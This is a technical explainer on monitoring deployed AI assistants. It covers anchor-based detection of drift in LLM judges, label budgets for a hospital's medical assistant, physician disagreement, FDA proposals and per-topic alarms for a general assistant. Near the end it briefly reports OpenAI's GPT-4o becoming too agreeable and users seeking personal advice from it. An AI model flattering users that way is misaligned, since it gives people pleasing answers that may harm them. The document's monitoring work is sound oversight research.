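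A second group of e-processes uses only the anchors. After every fifth item, the software picks one of 200 anchors at random and the strong judge scores it again. The monitor records the gap between this score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors once to get a baseline gap q. Each new gap g then multiplies one gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(q − g) and another's by 1 − λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet. The first gambler's wealth grows if the judge has become harsher, and the second's grows if it has become more lenient. Each of the five criteria has two gamblers, which makes ten in total, so the alarm level is 10/0.1 = 100.

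An anchor's gap depends on its answer, its human label and the judge, and only the judge can change. If the assistant suddenly broke down, or every patient began to ask about a different field, an unchanged judge would still give the anchors the same scores. The chance that this monitor ever raises a false alarm about the judge is therefore at most 10%, whatever happens to the assistant. Bias that the judge had from the start doesn't cause an alarm either, because it is part of the baseline.

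The main monitor has no such protection, because the strong judge also supplies its scores. If that judge becomes harsher, unchanged answers get lower scores and the main monitor eventually raises an alarm even though the assistant has not got worse. Li therefore compares the timing of the two alarms, using a *guard window* of W items. If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W items after the main alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If W items pass after the main alarm without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the assistant got worse.

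After a judge change, the rule blames the assistant only if

time of main alarm + W < time of anchor alarm

so the anchors have to react before the main monitor does, or at most W items later. More anchors and more frequent scoring make them faster. Having the strong judge score more of the ordinary items makes the problem worse, because misleading scores then reach the main monitor sooner. A wider window costs only time. At the hospital's 1,000 conversations a day, a window of 300 items would delay a verdict against the assistant by about seven hours.

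### How well the attribution worked

Li tested this with the same set-up as before. Each condition had 60 runs on the HelpSteer2 replies and on the TL;DR summaries of online posts, and any change started after item 300 of 1,200.

The first test was a real version change in the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, typically about 500 items (100 anchor scores) after it happened. Two of the 60 detections on HelpSteer2 seem to have been luck, since a later comparison that excludes early alarms has a detection rate of 97%. With 50 anchors and one score every 20 items, the anchors revealed the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

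The rule never attributed this version change to the assistant, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. The harder test used the original judge with a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. This lowered most HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15 and TL;DR scores by 0.10 to 0.23. Li also tried an artificial drop of 0.25. The table shows how often the verdict was that the judge had changed. The judge changed in all 120 runs, and in half of them the answers also got worse.

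| Judge change | Anchors | Guard window | HelpSteer2, of 120 | TL;DR, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | 200, one score every 5 items | 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, every 5 | 150 | 102 | 119 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, every 5 | 300 | 110 | 120 |
| Artificial drop | 200, every 5 | 50 | 120 | 114 |
| Artificial drop | 50, every 20 | 50 | 22 | 8 |

In all the remaining runs, the rule attributed the change to the assistant. With too few anchors, as in the last row, it took more than 400 items to detect the artificial drop, instead of about 130, and by then the main monitor had usually raised its alarm. The team would have known that something had changed but would usually have misidentified the cause. The stricter prompt was easier to identify on TL;DR because it changed the scores more there, so the anchors revealed it sooner.

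Li also ran an ordinary z-test on the same anchor scores, comparing the latest scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. The z-test raised false alarms in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed and 67% of such TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the anchor e-processes. Page–Hinkley, an older change detector that Li calibrated on 60 extra streams without changes, also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the lenient version change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

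Real judges' scores may vary a little more than they did in this test. Li collected each judge's scores once and replayed them, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A hospital whose judge varies from call to call should score every anchor several times to set the baseline.

The strong-judge sample, the anchors and the cheap judge together cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper arrangement cost 21% as much but missed most declines in quality. The saving hardly matters for the hospital, because at Li's prices the strong judge can score 1,000 answers a day for $1.56, and the full arrangement would save less than 60 cents of that. Long medical answers would cost more, but probably still only a few dollars a day. The hospital might as well use the strong judge on everything, as long as it speeds up the anchors or widens the window to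 match. Physicians' time is the larger expense, since labelling 200 anchors at four minutes each takes about 13 hours.

### What anchors leave undetected

The part of Li's monitor that detects a worse assistant relies on the strong judge, so it can detect only what that judge rates as worse. Across 28 combinations of topic and criterion on HelpSteer2, the share of declines it detected ranged from 0% to 100%. It did worst on mathematics and on the complexity and verbosity criteria.

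A more serious problem for the hospital is a new field in which the judge is unreliable. The anchors come from older questions, so their scores stay the same. If the judge is too harsh in the new field, the main monitor raises an alarm and the rule attributes it to the assistant, even though the assistant hasn't got worse. If the judge misses the assistant's errors there, neither alarm goes off. The guarantee covers alarms wrongly attributed to the judge, but not those wrongly attributed to the assistant.

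The hospital can close this gap by using physicians' labels instead of the strong judge's scores in the main monitor. A judge change then cannot cause a run of false alarms, and the anchors are used to explain the dashboard. If fresh labels show a lower catch rate while the anchor scores hold steady, the new questions are the likely cause. If the anchor scores have also moved, the judge has changed. However, a judge change that affects only one topic may barely move the scores on an anchor set that pools all topics.

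Anchor labels can also become outdated. When a guideline changes, a label that follows the old one is wrong, but the anchor set still treats it as correct. If the vendor then releases a judge that applies the new guideline, the anchor alarm correctly signals a change, but the hospital might respond by undoing an improvement. If the judge still applies the old guideline, its scores continue to match the outdated labels and the alarm doesn't go off. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically against the current standard. The hospital should also add anchors from any new field as soon as physicians have labelled some answers there.

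### Deciding what to do with a new judge

An anchor alarm doesn't show whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used machine-learning research proposals to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but on ordinary proposals the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of ordinary proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone reading only its comments might have missed the problem.

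Each of these failures needs a different response. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the hospital can recalibrate. If the new judge ranks answers in a different order, no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so the hospital has to grade the old answers again with the new judge or keep the old judge. If nearly all answers get the same score, it should not use the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose checking for these problems before the switch with a test of about 200 judge calls. One of the test's warning signs is that more than half the answers get the same score. This sign would not suit a judge that marks answers only as right or wrong, because at least half the answers will always get the same score.

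The test should use anchors from the hospital's own field, because a judge may behave differently in another. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, did not collapse when it graded code reviews. The hospital should not subtract the change on the anchors from the figure on its dashboard, because the two changes can differ in size. The anchors exaggerated the change for Gemma but understated it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, where it was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals.

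### Weekly samples and recalibration

Netflix uses judges to check the short explanations that accompany its recommendations. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how the company checks those judges. Each week at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The company then scores the judge and every individual rater against that verdict. It raises an alert if

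judge's score < raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

for any of several measures, such as the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects. It applies the same rule separately to newly added titles, where a change is most likely to appear first.

This allows for weeks in which the explanations are hard for people too. But a standard deviation from as few as three raters is very rough, and when the raters disagree more, the judge can get worse without causing an alert. No alert occurred during the five-week test, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule detects a failing judge. The weekly reading did help reviewers find explanations that met every formal requirement but were confusing. Kong and colleagues describe revising the guidelines for raters and judges when such a pattern recurs.

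The hospital can't collect as many ratings, because having three physicians rate each of 300 answers, at four minutes a rating, would take 60 hours of their time a week. The 140 answers it already labels each week include about 28 wrong ones when the error rate is 20%, so a weekly estimate of the catch rate would have a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points. Pooling four weeks of labels would halve the standard error.

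If the judge has become less accurate, the hospital can use recent labels to revise the judge's instructions. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic methods for this on chatbot conversations from online shopping, which people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge model stayed the same, but the mix of good and bad replies changed abruptly after 214 of the 500 conversation turns.

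Revising the judge's prompt helped before the change, but much of the benefit then disappeared. One method, which rewrote only the scoring rules, had cut a GPT judge's error by 54% compared with the original prompt. Immediately after the change, the error was 8% higher than the original prompt's, and by the end it was 32% lower. The new rules had probably become too specific to the earlier conversations. Most of the methods recovered only part of their earlier advantage.

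Revising the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large usually worked at least as well as revising it on a fixed schedule. With the most responsive setting, which looked at the last 20 scores, the rule-rewriting method had an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 on the schedule, but it also made more revisions. Kleinkop and colleagues assumed an immediate and reliable human score for every turn. At the hospital, 20 labels are a full day's work and some arrive late, so this setting would react more slowly.

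Revising the judge's prompt creates a new judge, even if the model stays the same. The hospital should measure the new judge's error rates on labels that it didn't use for the revision, and change judges only between steps of the prediction-powered monitor, so that the same judge grades all the answers in a step. It also has to score every anchor again, set a new baseline and restart the anchor e-processes, or the anchors will eventually raise an alarm about the hospital's own change. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, which is a reason to revise the judge only when the labels show a clear need.

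## Monitoring a medical assistant

A physician can label ten answers in 40 minutes at the pace Bologna and colleagues measured. Many hospitals could probably spare that much time every day, though it is half of what the earlier examples assumed. With so few labels, which answers the physician reads and what they look for matter a great deal, and some declines will still take months to detect.

### What counts as an error

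A patient's question seldom has one right answer, so HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers against criteria that physicians wrote for each test conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. If the maximum is 10, an answer that earns 7 points but loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion scores 0.3, so its loss (1 minus the score) is 0.7.

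Grading against written criteria works for a fixed set of test questions, but new questions from users have no criteria written for them. A long list of criteria can also make a grave error look small. If the good content is worth 50 points in total, a dangerous statement worth −10 points lowers the score by only 0.2 out of 1.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) bases its evaluation on harm to the patient instead. Its benchmark contains 100 cases based on real requests from general physicians to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is a harm of commission. The harm is severe if the action is rated 1 or 9. Across 24 AI systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions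 accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

If the physician labelled only whether anything in the answer is false, the hospital would therefore miss most of the dangerous answers. It could instead ask the physician to judge the worst harm likely to come to a patient who followed the answer and did nothing else. The instructions should also explain how to judge advice that an answer only implies, because Wu and colleagues' automatic grader often counted such advice as missing.

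### Ten labels a day

The table converts the earlier label counts into days, for a rise in the error rate from 20% to 29% and a fixed limit of 25%, unless stated otherwise. The judge's grades correlate at 0.6 with the physicians', and it grades 15 more conversations for every label, so the monitor uses 160 of the day's 1,000 conversations.

| Monitor | Labels to alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One planned check with an 80% chance of detection | 800 | 80 |
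| The same, with a judge | 530 | 53 |
| Running risk, tuned bound | 1,070 | 107 |
| The same, with a judge | 880 | 88 |
| The same, with a judge and a nominal risk estimated from 5,000 labels | 1,700 | 170 |
| One gambler | 900 | 90 |
| One gambler, with a judge that gives probabilities | 610 | 61 |
| New gambler at every label | at most 2,700 on average | 270 |
| The same, with a judge that gives probabilities | at most 1,850 on average | 185 |

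Over 61 days, the assistant gives about 5,500 more wrong answers than it would at its nominal rate. The running-risk and single-gambler monitors also take longer to raise an alarm after a healthy period, while the figures in the last two rows apply however long the assistant had been doing well.

The tolerance affects detection time more than the judge does. With a tolerance of 3 points instead of 5, a single gambler with the best bet needs about 380 labels, or 38 days, to detect the rise. With a tolerance of 7 points, detecting the same rise takes about 3,700 labels, or a year. A hospital that chooses 3 points must be prepared to act when the error rate is only slightly above 23%.

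### Severe errors and the average

So far a fatal dose and a forgotten follow-up appointment have counted the same. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's answers contain a severe error and another 18% a lesser one. If a severe error has a loss of 1 and a lesser one a loss of 0.2, the nominal risk is

0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.056

The hospital could monitor this weighted loss, the share of answers with any error, or the share with a severe error. The table sets each limit a quarter above the nominal value, which matches the 5-point tolerance for errors in general. It covers two cases, and in both the overall error rate rises to 29%. In the first, severe errors remain a tenth of all errors, so the share of answers with a severe error rises to 2.9%. In the second, 12% of answers in the new field contain a severe error, which raises the overall share to 5%. The figures are for a single gambler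 with the best bet and no healthy period.

| What the monitor tracks | Limit | Days if severe errors rise to 2.9% | Days if they rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted loss | 7% | 160 | 34 |
| Severe errors only | 2.5% | 1,180 | 37 |

Weighting by severity brings the alarm sooner if the new errors are unusually dangerous and delays it if they are not. The hospital can't know beforehand which will be true, but it can run all three monitors on the same labels. Dividing the false-alarm allowance between them lengthens each monitor's time to an alarm by about 30%, so the first alarm would come after roughly 45 days if the errors are unusually dangerous and 120 days if they are not.

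Labels for severe errors need extra care because severe errors are rare. If a physician wrongly labels 1% of the answers without severe errors as severe, a third of the severe labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three raters did. The hospital could have a second physician reread every answer that the first calls severe, which at these rates would be about one every three days. It should use the same procedure when it measures the nominal risk.

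A random sample of this size is too small to monitor still rarer errors. If one answer in 1,000 could kill a patient, ten labels a day will find such an answer about once every 100 days, and a tripling of the rate will add only 0.2 points to the average. This is why Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing samples can't systematically detect rare, severe failures. A partial remedy is the two-tier review that Kellogg and colleagues propose, in which a judge screens every answer and people read the ones it flags. If the judge caught 80% of the potentially lethal answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 11 answers a day. A physician could read those in 43 minutes and find four potentially lethal errors every five days. The physician's labels can't be used in the monitor, because flagged answers, like complaints, are not a random sample.

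### How far physicians agree

Another physician might label some of the same answers differently. The largest body of evidence on this comes from HealthBench, for which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which were judged by two physicians.

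Newer studies cover other kinds of judgement. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians graded answers against criteria adapted to Japan. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked five models' answers as correct or not. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians rated how much harm an omission would do. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' scores from earlier studies and compared judges with them on five tasks, such as scoring a list of possible diagnoses. In the table, kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

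| Source | What the graders judged | Physicians with each other | Judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a criterion | unanimous in 77.5% of cases | GPT-4.1 about as close as another physician |
| *JHealthBench-L* | The same, in Japanese | 75.6%, κ 0.51 | – |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether an answer is correct | 80–89%, κ 0.56–0.66 | – |
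| *IatroBench* | Severity of an omission | 69%, κ 0.58 | 69%, κ 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether an answer includes a given action | κ 0.78 | κ 0.80 |
| Buckley and colleagues | Five scoring tasks | 67–95% | 68–91% for the best frontier model on each task |

Model judges agreed with physicians most on the narrowest question, whether a particular action appears in the answer. Judges often agreed with physicians as closely as other physicians did, but no single judge did so everywhere. In Buckley and colleagues' comparison of three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the lowest scores on published diagnostic puzzles, an average of 71% when physicians gave 88%. On emergency cases it gave the highest scores, an average of 82% when physicians gave 78%.

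Whether a judge seems lenient also depends on which physician it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, and concludes that a judge must be validated separately for each grading criterion.

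These figures also suggest that the judge's assumed correlation of 0.6 in the running example is realistic. When two graders flag the same share of answers, kappa equals the correlation between their verdicts. A judge that agreed with a physician as well as the Japanese or German physicians agreed with each other would therefore have a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.65.

A hospital can train a weaker judge on its own labels. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. The model's agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points, and on three of the five tasks it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another. The model runs on a single graphics processor, so patient data can stay in the hospital. However, it also learns the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores, including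 any undesirable ones. The hospital also couldn't then use the same labels to correct the judge.

### What disagreement does to the estimate

Wrong verdicts by physicians make a rise in the assistant's errors look smaller. The earlier example assumed that only 5% of verdicts were wrong, but the HealthBench figures suggest a higher rate. If each physician errs with probability q, independently of the others, two physicians disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so a 22.5% disagreement rate means that q is about 13%. A true error rate of 20% then looks like 27.8%, and 29% looks like 34.4%. This estimate is crude, because HealthBench's figure is for single criteria and its physicians disagreed mostly on borderline answers, but it shows two ways a monitor could fail.

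First, a fixed limit of 25% would set off an alarm even when the assistant is healthy. The hospital has to either measure the nominal risk with the same labelling procedure that it uses later or correct the limit, which here would become 31.5%. Second, the rise shrinks from 9 points to 6.7. Even with the corrected limit, a single gambler needs about 1,800 labels instead of 900, which would take half a year at ten a day.

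Taking a majority vote of three physicians on each answer would reduce their error rate to under 5% but would be a poor use of their time, because the alarm would need about 1,100 answers and therefore 3,400 readings, nearly twice as many as with one physician per answer. Labeling more answers once each is better for the monitor. Having a second physician read perhaps one answer in ten would still be worthwhile, because it measures how often physicians disagree.

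The choice of labelling physician seems to matter less than what the physician can see. In the HealthBench data, differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, at 13.4%. The labelling physician should therefore see the whole conversation and any record that the assistant used.

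A shift towards vaguer questions could look like a decline in accuracy. If 30% of the traffic moved from clear questions to vague ones while the true error rate stayed at 20%, the measured error rate would rise by just under 2 points in this model. That rise is within the tolerance but takes up a large part of it.

### Alarms for specialties, languages and patient groups

A field with 30% of the traffic gets about three of the ten random labels each day. A gambler who bets only on that field needs 26 labels, which take about nine days to collect. If the hospital watches 20 fields, the gambler needs 46 labels, which take about 15 days.

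Those times also assume that the field was weak from the start. To avoid this assumption, the hospital can start a new bet with every label in each field and raise an alarm when the total value of a field's bets reaches 10,000. The average delay is then at most about 80 labels from the weak field, or 27 days. Since the hospital collects 3,650 labels a year, the chance of a false alarm in any field during a year is at most 3,650/10,000, or 37%. The chance would approach 37% only if every field stayed at its limit.

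The same labels can also be used for strata based on language and patient group. An answer to a Spanish-speaking parent about a child's epilepsy counts towards neurology, Spanish and children. More strata mean more chances of a false alarm, but allowing for this when going from 20 strata to 40 only raises the number of labels needed in the affected stratum from 46 to 51. The bigger problem is that small strata get few labels. A field with 5% of the traffic gets one label every two days, so collecting 46 takes three months unless the hospital gives that field extra labels.

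Each specialty needs its own limit, because the assistant may always have been weaker in neurology than in obstetrics. The hospital has far too few labels to estimate 20 nominal risks precisely. A limit that the specialists consider clinically acceptable is easier to set, and it means the same thing every month.

Translating the grading criteria into another language may not be enough. *JHealthBench-L* compared machine-translated criteria with versions that physicians had adapted to Japanese drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers. On the criteria that differed, 17.7% of verdicts changed, against 7.3% when the judge repeated the same grading. The models' average scores changed by less than 3 points, so the problem was hard to see from the averages. A hospital that uses criteria from another country should have a local physician revise them.

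### When the advice changes the outcome

Grading advice by what happened to the patient can make correct warnings look wrong, because treatment may prevent the illness the assistant warned about. The model that predicts readmissions has the same problem. Suppose the assistant sends 100 patients to the emergency department, and 40 of them would have become seriously ill at home. If treatment prevents 30 of those illnesses, only 10 patients become seriously ill, and 90 of the 100 warnings look mistaken when only 60 were.

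*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines the simplest remedy, counting only patients who got no extra treatment. The model rated most of these patients as low-risk, and the group changes as clinicians come to trust the model, so the model's overall error rate in this group can mislead. A valid monitor can compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether a tenth of those with a 10% predicted risk still fall ill. This requires treatment decisions to depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or any remaining bias to stay constant over time. If clinicians treat nearly everyone at high risk, too few untreated patients remain for the monitor to detect a problem quickly.

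A chatbot usually gives advice without a numerical risk, so the hospital can't make this comparison. Physicians can grade the text instead, without waiting for outcomes. If the assistant calls a melanoma a harmless mole, the mistake may not be discovered for a year, and by then the assistant will have answered another 365,000 questions. The hospital can still use outcomes later to check the physicians' labels.

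A new guideline can raise the measured error rate from one day to the next. The alarm is then correct, and the fix is to update the assistant's sources. The hospital should record which guideline each label followed, and regrade the affected part of its baseline before comparing old figures with new ones.

### After an alarm

Kellogg and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who is responsible for finding the cause. That person could start by asking a second physician to reread the latest 20 wrong answers from the affected stratum, which takes 80 minutes. They could then check the assistant's version, recent guideline changes and, if the alarm used a judge, the anchor scores.

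In the meantime, the hospital can send questions from the affected field to its staff and leave the assistant running for other fields. Switching it off completely could also harm patients. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than with any AI system they tested. The right comparison for a hospital is the care patients would get without the assistant, which is usually better than nothing but may be slow.

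Repairing the assistant may not require a new model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest first revising the prompt, the connected tools or the database the assistant retrieves its sources from. If the trouble comes from how people use the assistant, a clearer interface or user training may help more. Kellogg and colleagues also want staff to practise important tasks without AI, so that the hospital can take a failing system offline. A second model can serve as a stopgap. In Wu and colleagues' tests, having one model review another's answers reduced potential harm, but only when the reviewer was a strong model.

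### Medical models in use

Medical use of language models is already widespread. Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, for clinical questions. Neither figure measures how often the answers are wrong.

Clinicians may not follow a model's advice even when it is good. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them, and they still scored below the leading models alone. Monitoring only the assistant's answers would miss these omissions, so a hospital whose assistant advises clinicians could also label some of the clinicians' final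 decisions.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. Clinicians rated 1.6% of the replies from the assistant that Unell and colleagues studied during daily use, but they chose which ones to rate, so the ratings can't support a guarantee on false alarms.

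### Do statistical tests suit language models?

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should consist of hypothesis tests with stated error rates, because such tests are reproducible and fit what regulators expect. They propose first testing whether the data have changed since deployment and, if they have, testing whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. They deliberately limit the proposal to predictive models, such as those that calculate a patient's risk, and leave out language models.

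Kellogg and colleagues object that a language model has no training population from which patients could drift away. This weakens the case for the first stage, which checks the data for changes, but not for the second, which tests performance. For a language model, the hospital should run the second stage all the time rather than wait for the first to find a change, because a vendor might update the model while patients keep asking the same questions. The first stage would then find no change, and so wouldn't trigger a performance test.

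Kellogg and colleagues would also organise monitoring around capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of separate tasks. In their invented example, three summarising tools each omit information too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. Pooling the reports reveals that the omissions occur when the input is very long. This approach works with statistical alarms, because a capability can be one more stratum. The hospital could add a stratum for long conversations with almost no increase in false alarms.

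### What the FDA has proposed

The United States has not yet settled its official policy on monitoring medical language models. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The comment period ended on October 19.

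The options in the paper resemble parts of the hospital's plan. They include repeating benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of answers, and monitoring for declining performance, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect updates to models they rent. DHInsights quotes a suggestion to compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians. Physicians often disagree, so the result would depend on how the panel reaches that consensus.

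The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years. It also points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as medical devices, or how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require.

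FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device in advance, so that it can make them without a new application. FDA still lists its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life as a document to finalise. For now, the hospital has to choose its own tolerance, number of labels and limit on false alarms.

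## Monitoring a general-purpose assistant

A company whose assistant writes code, drafts letters and gives personal advice can usually pay for far more labels than a hospital can. But it has more trouble deciding what to compare those labels with, because people keep finding new uses for the assistant and want something different from it in each.

### A baseline without a normal mix of questions

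Suppose that in January 40% of conversations are about code, 10% ask for personal advice and 50% are about everything else. The assistant errs 10% of the time on code, 40% on advice and 20% on the rest, so its overall error rate is 18%. By June, advice has grown to 25% of conversations, while code has shrunk to 30% and the rest to 45%. The overall error rate is now 22%, although the error rate on each topic hasn't changed.

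The company can compute June's error rate twice, once with June's topic shares and once with January's. Keeping January's shares is like measuring inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month. The error rate is 22% with June's shares and 18% with January's, so the change in topics explains the whole rise. If the rate with January's shares had also risen, it would have meant that the assistant had got worse or that the questions within some topic had become harder.

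A fixed basket can't include a use that hardly existed in January. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports, for example, that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. A new topic like this has no nominal risk. The company could use its first few hundred labels on that topic as the baseline, but that would accept whatever quality the assistant had when the users arrived. An absolute limit on risk is safer where mistakes are serious.

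The loss also has to differ between topics. Software can test whether a program works, but the quality of a letter is partly a matter of taste, and someone who asks for advice may be happiest with an answer that harms them. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. If the company averaged the losses from failed programs and tactless condolence letters, nobody could act on the result, so it's better to give each topic its own loss and limit.

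Judges help less here too. A company seldom has a judge much better than its best assistant, and Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge without that advantage can replace at most half of the labels.

### Fifty topics and one false-alarm budget

Take 50 topics of equal size and 100 random labels a day, or two per topic. To keep the numbers comparable with the hospital's, every topic has a limit of 25%, and the company accepts a 2.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. One gambler bets on each topic. The company divides the 2.5% equally, as the hospital did with its 20 fields. That leaves 0.05% per topic, so each gambler has to reach a wealth of

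50 / 0.025 = 2,000

The alarm level of 2,000 is 50 times the single gambler's level of 40, but a winning gambler's wealth grows exponentially, so the wait only roughly doubles (ln 2,000 / ln 40 = 2.06). The table assumes that one topic is over its limit from the start and that its gambler uses the best bet.

| Error rate in the affected topic | Labels if it is the only topic monitored | Labels if it is one of 50 | Days at two labels a day |
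|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 900 | 1,840 | 920 |
| 35% | 150 | 310 | 155 |
| 50% | 26 | 53 | 26 |

As at the hospital, spreading the labels thinly adds much more time than dividing the budget does. If all 100 daily labels came from the affected topic, the company would collect 53 in about half a day, but it doesn't know in advance which topic will be affected.

The shares of the budget needn't be equal. If the company reserves half of it for health questions, the gambler for that topic needs a wealth of only 80, which takes about 30 labels instead of 53 at a 50% error rate. The other 49 topics then need 58 labels each, so giving one dangerous topic a larger share adds only about five labels to each of the others. Testing three losses per topic instead of one raises the number of tests to 150, and each still needs only about 60 labels.

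The company can do slightly better by averaging the wealth of all 50 gamblers and raising an alarm when the average reaches 40. The guarantee is the same, and the alarm never comes later than when one gambler reaches 2,000, because that alone lifts the average to 40. If a fault hits ten topics equally, each of their gamblers needs to reach only 200, which takes about 37 labels. But this alarm shows only that some topic is over its limit, so someone still has to find out which.

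These gamblers lose money while a topic is healthy, which may be for years in a popular assistant. The company can avoid this problem by starting a new gambler with every label. If it can accept an average of one false alarm a year across all topics, it sets the alarm level at 36,500, the number of labels it collects in a year. The average delay after a jump to 50% is then at most 89 labels from the affected topic, or about 44 days.

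### Seven changes and how long they lasted

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI have both published accounts of periods when their assistants got worse. In the seven cases below, the company had changed the model, the product around it or the servers that run it. Drift in users' questions did not cause the declines, so the accounts can't show how well anyone detects it, but they do show what signals the companies had and how long repairs took. The dates come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

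| What changed | Introduced | Fixed or undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters appeared in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude: the likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4–12 | 9–18 |
| ChatGPT: GPT-4o became too agreeable | April 24, 2025 | April 28–29 | 4–5 |
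| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning disappeared | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code: a new instruction demanded brevity | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

### Claude in August 2025

The first fault sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message.

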